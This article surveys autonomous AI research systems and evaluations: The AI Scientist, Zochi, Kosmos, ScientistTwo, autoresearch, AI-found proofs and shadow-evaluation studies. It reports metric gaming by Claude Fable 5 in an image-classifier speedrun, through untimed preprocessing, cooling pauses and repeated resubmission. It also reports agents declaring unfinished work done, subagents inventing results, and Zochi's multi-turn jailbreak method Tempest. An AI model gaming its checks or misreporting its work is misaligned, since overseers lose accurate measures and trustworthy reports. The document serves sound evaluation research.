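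People chose among the system's outputs, although UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* describes the process as running without any human assistance. They did not edit the ideas, code or text of these papers, but they kept the most promising outputs at each stage, then selected three papers that suited the workshop, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. Lu and colleagues note that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. That supports the claim that AI wrote them, but it doesn't show how often an unselected paper would pass peer review. Even with selection, one success in three is no better than the workshop's usual rate, although three papers are far too few to estimate a rate. Passing peer review is also weak evidence that a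 paper's claims are true.

### Better models and larger searches

Lu and colleagues ran the system with models released between 2023 and mid-2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. With the best models, the average paper came close to borderline for a workshop. The average score also rose with more computing, as the tree grew to 30 nodes, but it stayed between 3 and 4 out of 10.

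Better models seem to raise the quality of the papers without a breakthrough in harness design. But the reviewer that scores the papers sees only the finished PDF, so a better model may score higher by writing a more convincing paper about an equally poor experiment. The trend in scores also does not show whether the system has become better at noticing its own mistakes, and it ends with models that are now more than a year old.

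### Tests by outsiders

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first thorough independent test, described in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They used the template mode with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They wrote the starting program and supplied two ideas, and the AI Scientist added ten more.

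The literature search was poor. It labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, which is a well-known training technique, and both ideas that people had supplied. Beel and colleagues blame its reliance on keyword matching. The resulting papers had a median of five references each, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran, because Aider kept cycling through faulty versions of the same code. Some of those that ran were wrong. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy with less computation by evaluating it on fewer divisions of the data. The system planned to compare four values of a setting but used 2 throughout, and it did not rerun the standard method. Its paper then reported that e-fold cross-validation beat the standard method, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. Another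 paper presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The built-in reviewer rejected all seven, but mostly for other reasons, such as using a single small dataset, and it missed the most serious flaws. It also rejected nine out of ten human papers, half of which had been accepted at their venues. This earlier reviewer was too strict, while the one in *Nature* was too lenient, so readers can learn little from either reviewer's verdict unless they know which model produced it.

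The seven papers cost $42 in model fees and took about 25 hours of human work, not counting installation. Fifteen of those hours went into the starting program. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still called the speed and price remarkable. They tested only one topic, one dataset and one old model, so the failure rates they found no longer represent the state of the art.

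Some of the same problems appear in the template-free version. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared it with two other systems on 12 topics. One paper from the template-free version reported using MadGraph and Pythia, two standard programs for simulating particle collisions, but its code only fitted a simple formula to data it had made up. Another claimed to simulate the noise in a quantum computer, but its code contained no noise model. Both programs ran without errors, so a check for crashes would not have caught either problem.

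### Three other designs

The company Intology says its AI system, Zochi, was the first to get a paper into the main programme of a top conference. Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper* says that people supplied only a research area, new methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Zochi chose to study attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, designed a method called Tempest, and ran the experiments. Tempest explores many possible conversations as a tree and builds on partial successes. The evaluation scripts used standard datasets that stayed fixed throughout, so that Zochi could not improve its results by changing the test. Tempest succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo every time and against GPT-4 97% of the time.

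ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper in 2025. It had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before, so this was a much harder test than a workshop. But people also did more than in the workshop test, making the figures, fixing small errors, checking all the results and code before submission, and writing the replies to reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) accordingly lists Zochi as an assistant to which human oversight is integral. Intology submitted only this paper, which it considered worth publishing, so the acceptance does not show how good Zochi's typical paper is.

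Kosmos works on data that scientists already have. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. Summaries of the results go into a shared, structured record called a world model, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. Its predecessor, Robin, shared much less information between its agents. An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, and every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis.

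Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the underlying code or papers, and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature. Only 11 of the 19 statements that combined the two into an interpretation were accurate (57.9%). That last figure is rough because the sample is small, but researchers use such interpretations to decide what to do next.

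One of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present shows the strength and the limit of this design. Kosmos was given measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled, and was asked to explain how cooling protects the brain. It found that cooled brains seemed to recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which human researchers had also concluded from the same data in work not yet published. It then tried to rule out the rival explanation that the brains were making these molecules from scratch, but it could not, because the data recorded amounts at a single moment and not rates of production. A scientist could order a new measurement, but Kosmos has to work with the dataset it was given.

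*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Google Cloud AI Research. The researchers gave it the problems and code of 107 recent papers from leading machine-learning conferences and had it look for better methods. For each paper, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas to fix them, and tests the most novel ideas on a small part of the benchmark before running the promising ones in full. A critic agent accepts, rejects or sends back the work at most stages.

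Unlike The AI Scientist, it can revise the idea itself. One agent proposes new ideas based on the records of successful and failed ones, and the system also keeps trying unused ideas from its first list to avoid getting stuck on one approach. After the ablations and a first draft, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the paper. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms. A final reviewer can send the project back to change the method, and the system keeps the change only if the results improve. If no idea beats the published method, the system stops without writing a paper.

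| System | What people supply | What checks the work | Where people intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-free | A topic | Code that runs, AI critics, an AI reviewer | Choosing among outputs and selecting papers to submit |
| Zochi | A research area | Fixed evaluation scripts, its makers, conference reviewers | Figures, checks of code and results, replies to reviewers |
| Kosmos | An objective and a dataset | Citations to code and papers, then experts | Choosing the data and judging the findings |
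| ScientistTwo | A published problem with its code | Benchmarks, AI critics, an AI reviewer | Choosing the problems |

### Does ScientistTwo outperform people?

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, with an average relative gain of 25.2%. The median gain was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. Nam and colleagues reran the code for 49 of the papers and reproduced the reported scores each time. But the system uses the full benchmark both to pick its best idea and to report its results, so some of the gain may come from choosing the luckiest of several attempts, a problem that human researchers also have.

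The claim about paper quality rests mostly on AI reviewers. ScholarPeer gave the system's papers 7.5 on average, higher than the human papers they started from, but the system had revised those papers to please ScholarPeer. Nam and colleagues therefore also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the loop. They scored 49 of the papers after different numbers of review rounds:

| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford score | Stanford accepts |
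|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round raised both reviewers' scores, so the extra experiments probably improved the papers. The second round raised only the score from the reviewer inside the loop.

ScientistTwo's advantage over people largely disappears with the Stanford reviewer. Its papers averaged 5.7, slightly above the human papers from NeurIPS 2025 (5.5) and ICLR 2026 (5.2) but below those from ICML 2026 (6.1), which the conference had selected as spotlights. The average across all 107 human papers is 5.8. The reviewer would have accepted 88% of the human papers and 72% of ScientistTwo's. The 72% excludes the 21 problems on which the system produced no paper.

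Nine experienced human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with the human originals and rated them equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's papers for breadth of experiments and slightly preferred the human papers for soundness of methods. That is a strong result for a system that takes two to three days and about $3,800 per problem, and it is far beyond what Beel and colleagues saw 19 months earlier. It supports the claim that the system matches humans on this kind of task, but not that it surpasses them.

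Nam and colleagues also audited the papers for faults that Google Research's *Science One Framework* had described in earlier systems, such as citations to papers that do not exist and methods that do not match the code. Without dedicated repair agents, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, and one solution had exploited the rules of its task. With these agents, all 49 remaining papers passed. However, the repair agents look for the same faults as the audit, so passing it is weak evidence against other kinds of error.

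ScientistTwo can also build on its own work. It started with a published method for splitting text into the fragments that language models read, and improved on it by 10.9%. It then improved on its own method by 9.6%, and on that one by 8.2%. The problem and the measure of success stayed the same throughout. Nam and colleagues describe the system's work as local refinement of algorithms and leave the search for fundamentally new theory to future work.

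## In which kinds of research do autonomous systems already succeed?

Autonomous systems have had their clearest successes in research where the verifier is exact and fast and takes few resources to run. ScientistTwo did this kind of research, on problems that came with a benchmark, so it could test an idea by running a program. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program can check a whole proof. In machine learning, agents now improve training programs that experts had spent years tuning.

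*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found the same pattern in a survey of 1,250 papers about AI systems that take part in their own improvement. It ranks verifiers from proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest, and the systems with stronger verifiers have shown stronger improvement. This finding comes from reading the literature, not from an experiment that varied only the verifier, but simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect it.

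### Generate-and-check search

In generate-and-check search, a model proposes a candidate, a verifier tests it, and the harness keeps it or throws it away. The cycle then repeats, usually with earlier results added to the model's instructions. The model does not have to be right often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

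1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of producing at least one success. A system with this success rate is useful only if there is a quick way to tell which attempts succeeded.

But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. When Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. If 500 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, include only 25 distinct ones, the chance of at least one success drops to 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%.

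Errors by the verifier do more damage. Suppose it passes every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. The share of accepted attempts that are good is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Running the search for longer does not help, because it adds good and bad results in the same proportion. The table shows the expected results of 500 attempts, of which five are good.

| Verifier | Bad attempts it passes | Good share of what it accepts |
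|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0 | 100% |
| Passes 1% of bad attempts | About 5 | 50% |
| Passes 5% of bad attempts | About 25 | 17% |
| Two independent checks, each passing 5% | About 1 | 80% |

A second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. Rerunning a test that has a loophole doesn't help, because it will pass the same bad attempt every time.

The speed of checking limits how many attempts a system can make. Making 500 attempts in a row takes about 42 hours if each check takes five minutes, and about 42 years if each takes a month.

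### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

Karpathy's autoresearch is close to the simplest version of this search that works. A person writes a file of instructions. The agent edits a second file, which holds a small language model and the code that trains it. A third file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and measures the model's error on text outside the training data. Each training run lasts five minutes. If the error has fallen after a run, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

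The measure of error is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. It does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still compare scores fairly.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This second check was valuable because the five-minute score depends partly on luck. Some of the gains came from changing the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training, rather than from improving the method.

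Critics told Karpathy that this was only AutoML, older methods that also search for better model designs by running many experiments. Those methods mostly pick changes at random or by evolutionary rules. Karpathy replied that a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments is far more powerful. The loop is old, but a better generator raises *p*, which strongly affects the chance of success.

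Autoresearch follows a single line of edits, so it discards any change that hurts now but would pay off later. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps many programs at once and works in five steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. The harness draws a program from a database of earlier attempts and shows it to the model along with a few others.
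3. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, writes a set of edits.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, often with quick tests first so that poor candidates fail early.
5. The harness stores the program with its scores and returns to step 2.

The database keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, which makes the attempts less alike.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and also works for complex numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check whether such a method is correct by writing out the algebra. Chen and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

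### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program called the kernel can check every step. A model can try a proof, read the error message and try again, as it does with ordinary code. Mistakes can still get in if the formal statement does not mean what people think it means, or if the checking software has a bug.

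On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* · log *x*. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions.

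The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
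- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded on the day of the announcement that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the whole proof in about 28 minutes, whereas human referees can take years over a proof of a few hundred pages.

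Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the work to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished Alpöge and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The account's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16. Claude did much of the hardest work, but the project was a collaboration, not autonomous research, because a specialist chose the problem and the line of attack.

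### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and other results

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came closer to autonomous research. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem.

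An internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

Lean confirms that a formal proof is valid, but not that a printed paper describes the same theorem. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic used AI models to make that comparison, and OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Such a mismatch was less likely for the Riemann proof, because the formal statement had been public and vetted before anyone proved it.

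People checked a third result. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, relays the three researchers' account that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas and they verified, simplified and clarified them. Two days later, Iman Gholami and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi (2026) cited the paper in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, on a related problem.

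Also in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs, on the same day, of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had long treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can find a determinant with relatively few additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. As Aaronson notes, the bounds are still far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method uses for an *n* × *n* matrix.

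### The human work behind the proofs

An internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several classic problems, including 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The run that found the 3SUM algorithm had no human input, but the model had already learned from decades of published work. One of the theorists who wrote up the proof recognised the approach. The theorist's own group had tried it years earlier, written some notes and given up.

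The theorist gave those notes and two published papers to two commercially available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Within half an hour, each model had refuted a set of conjectures that stood in the way, and each reached the main result after a second prompt. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts to refute the conjectures. The notes showed the models where to look, though they did not solve the problem. The experiment is suggestive at best, because each model was run only once with the notes. The theorist also knew by then that the approach would work, which nobody starting the project would have known.

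A checked proof can also be hard for people to use. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some of the results had Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the proof impossible to read without AI help.

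Wang and colleagues' conditions for scientific closure include independent checking and the ability of researchers to contest and reuse a result. Formal proofs meet the first condition better than most human papers do, because Lean, which checks them, is quite unlike the model that wrote them. The second condition takes longer to meet. People can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof, but they usually need the ideas in the proof to solve the next problem.

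### Fixed metrics in machine learning

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set error as fast as possible. It began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes, and 77 successive records had cut this to 1.4 minutes by early 2026. Only four of the recent improvements were credited to AI systems. One replaced loops with faster library calls and another merged two operations on the graphics processor (GPU), each saving about 1%. People had contributed deeper ideas, such as Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model at each training step, which cut the time by 21% and was later used to train much larger models.

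This record is already old, and the later agents that Prime Intellect tested on a version of the contest made larger gains. It still shows why the number of improvements is not very informative, since twenty small adjustments may add up to a useful speed-up without containing any idea that carries over to other work.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, also from 2026, applied the same kind of search to a problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, since people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a training method recovers:

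share recovered = (strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Agents proposed methods, trained models with them and compared the scores. Their best methods recovered far more of the gap than human researchers' methods did. Before the agents started, people had already defined a numerical score for answers to this seemingly open-ended question.

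### When agents game the metric

In the contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy, the agents started from code that people and other systems had heavily optimised. The best earlier time was 1.978 seconds. Claude Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, by starting with small versions of the images and enlarging them during training. Researchers had long used this technique on larger image collections, but not in this contest. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered it but never tried it. Neither model could improve on the best code, so the organisers gave them an older, slower program to work on.

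During the run, however, the scoring program had credited Fable 5 with a gain of 22%. Much of the difference came from changes that did not make training more efficient:

- It prepared the training images before the clock started, although the earlier program did this work while the clock was running.
- It added a pause of 60 seconds before each timed run, so that the processor could cool down and then run faster.
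- It submitted copies of the same code again and again in the hope of landing on a faster machine.

The organisers found these changes by inspecting the code, then removed them and ran the program 200 times. More repetitions alone would not have been enough, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct for an untimed pause, which lowers every measurement.

In several runs, Fable 5 reported that its legitimate work was finished, and the harness prompted it to keep improving the score because budget remained. The gaming often began right after that message. When a search must continue until the budget runs out and stopping the clock early carries no penalty, an agent is rewarded for finding that loophole once real improvements become scarce. An evaluator that times all the work on a fixed type of machine closes these particular loopholes, but a person has to anticipate the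 loopholes first.

### Who chooses the target

Karpathy wrote that agents can improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient proxy, such as results from a smaller model. In Kahn's account, Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to work this way, with many agents tuning small models, the most promising ideas moving on to larger ones, and people contributing only marginally, if at all. Karpathy's own training code was only 630 lines long, vastly shorter than a leading model's. An agent can make such gains without deciding what is worth improving, and whether they add up to fully automated AI research is a separate question.

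People made that decision in nearly all the cases above. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, theorists had built a field around the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the organisers of the speedruns picked the model, the data and the target. Chen and colleagues divide the problem of setting a research direction into verification, which better checkers can improve, and choosing what deserves to be evaluated, which a stronger verifier does not help with.

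In the warm-up example, autoresearch could find out overnight whether warm-up lowers a small model's error, because the score measures that directly. But the researcher also wanted to know why warm-up helps. That requires someone to think of rival explanations and design runs whose results would differ depending on which one is right. The version with the lowest error may not be the one that distinguishes between them.

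## What happens when agents are given an open research question?

An open-ended research question has no fixed metric or reference answer, so the researcher has to decide what evidence would settle it. A program can't grade the result, and if someone has already published an answer, an agent may find it online or remember it from training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoid both problems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

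The first two shadow evaluations used papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on either paper's research question, and the authors rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

### The questions and the grades

The first question was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Training a model further on cheerful text changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Researchers can treat this change as a direction and adjust how far the model moves along it. The agent had to find out whether it could use such directions to break a persona into parts, measure it and control it. It also had to test whether the directions were independent of one another and whether they affected behaviour it had not trained for.

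The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It reads labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy can drop without warning when the unlabelled rows differ from the labelled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, stay silent when the data changed harmlessly, and work without new labels. The alarm also had to exploit a property specific to this type of model.

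The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had a cloud computer, web access, $3,000 of model credit, a separate GPU budget, and six days. It could check its spending and remaining time at any moment and hand work to subagents. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had access to three outside AI reviewing tools.

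| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both graders objected to the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, thought its results came from choices the agent made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, found little in it beyond established methods run on more datasets.

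### One run from start to finish

In the personas run, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours to explore them. The instructions told both agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent acting as a critic judged that they had explored enough. The run then went as follows:

1. After about five hours, the agent had some positive results from its first method. The critic approved the exploration at the first request, and the agent dropped the other two methods.
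2. The agent had hoped to show that trained traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, and it gave up this claim within the first ten hours.
3. It then put its computing into the negative result, repeating the experiment on several Qwen models of different sizes and on a Llama model.
4. The reviewing subagent scored the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments that the review called for.
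5. One of these compared the agent's method with a rival that steers a model by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. With equal training budgets, the comparison overturned the paper's headline claim.
6. The agent reported that the paper was finished, although its own reviewer still rated it a weak reject. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another 24 hours.
7. It used nine of those hours to test a new method on three GPUs. The method clearly failed, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

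The paper scored 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10 in its four internal reviews, while the number of weaknesses listed rose from 10 to 20. By the end, the agent had spent $1,130 of its $3,000 in model credit and $392 of its $500 GPU budget. It could have afforded much more reading, planning and rethinking, but not many more experiments.

Exploration ended early partly because the harness let an AI critic waive the 48-hour rule. But a stricter critic did not help much. In the TabPFN run, the critic twice refused to waive the rule and the agent kept exploring into the second day, yet its paper got the lower grade.

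### Five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two of the study's authors. The team sorts the failures into five kinds.

**The personas agent showed poor judgement about what a good paper needs.** It picked five traits by hand: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. When it expanded the set to ten, the results no longer held. Africa wanted a principled set, such as the five traits psychologists use to describe personality. The agent also trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well.

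**Uncreative responses to criticism.** When a review found a fundamental flaw, the agents usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of reframing the question or designing a stronger test of the same hypothesis. By the final review, the personas paper contained what the agent's own reviewer called "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

**Failure to backtrack.** The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods. Nguyen objected that a few failed attempts cannot establish such a general claim. The individual results were probably right, because Nguyen had also found that such internal signals don't work. The agent could have started a subagent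 with no memory of the failed attempts, but both agents rarely did this.

The agents showed poor awareness of time and money. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in that time because they learn from human data, and people work much more slowly.

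Over several days, the agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start. Each agent had one $60 credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but the TabPFN agent never used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

These categories overlap. An agent that answers a damning review by adding a caveat is responding uncreatively, failing to backtrack, and misjudging how bad the paper is.

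### Why the reviews did not help

The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders found later, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. It was also somewhat too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

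The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts of both papers. Both agents cited this in their final reports and gave too little weight to the harsher reviews. Nam and colleagues used the same tool as an outside judge of ScientistTwo's papers. Its leniency here is a reason to trust the acceptance rates it gave those papers less, though not necessarily its comparisons between papers.

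The internal reviewer's harshness does not show that it can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

### What the agents did well

The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. It resolved every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw itself.

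Both graders thought the first hypotheses were sensible and resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent also produced one finding that interested Africa. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the bad behaviour did not spread.

Kirgis and colleagues read the model's raw output and the code, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish, but gave them up when the evidence contradicted them. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been explicitly told to double-check their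 work, caught every case before the final draft. However, one agent made the mistake of saving an access token in its project's code repository.

Some of the researchers on the study thought settling so early on a negative result was close to reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as deceiving the verifier into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. The task may also have encouraged negative papers, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

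Before the runs, 12 of the study's collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and most expected creativity and judgement to be the obstacle. They were less accurate about the agents' engineering and honesty. Of the 11 who answered a question about specific problems, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, and seven expected it to report results selectively.

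### A different model and harness

A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. If the agent stopped while it still had time and credit, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the harness started the agent again.

This agent instead spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began to test one at scale. With a few hundred dollars left for writing, it produced a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices.

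The outcome was otherwise similar. The experiments were too small to support firm conclusions, the paper made no new contribution, and the agent honestly reported a negative result. The one improvement over the earlier run was that this agent found a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the Opus agent had mostly simulated changes in its datasets.

Two pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had the same failures, along with a much worse literature review and worse writing, so more reasoning clearly helped. Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the pilot logs and asked it to improve the harness. It made much the same mistake as the agents by making sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

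### How much two papers can show

The study covers two questions, both from empirical machine learning, and five runs, including the pilots. The original authors graded only the two main runs. This is enough to show that these agents can fail in these ways, but not to estimate how often they would fail on other questions.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had spent months answering the same question in a different way. Africa remarked in a side note that the agent had missed the point of his own team's paper, a comparison a blind reviewer could not have made. But his formal objections do not depend on that comparison, and the agent's own reviewer, which saw only the PDF, raised many of them too.

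People intervened three times. They worked around the OpenClaw bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite drafts that were almost unreadable. The extension and the rewrite could only have helped the agents. The workaround's effect is harder to assess. It restarted the agent's session whenever the bug appeared, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The agent lost accumulated context with each restart, which could have contributed to the instruction drift. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much because the two runs failed in similar ways despite having different numbers of restarts, but this is weak evidence with only one run per question.

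The original authors had much more time and far more computing. More of either might have helped the agents produce a better paper, but neither agent used up the time and computing it had, and the graders complained more about which experiments the agents chose than about how many they ran.

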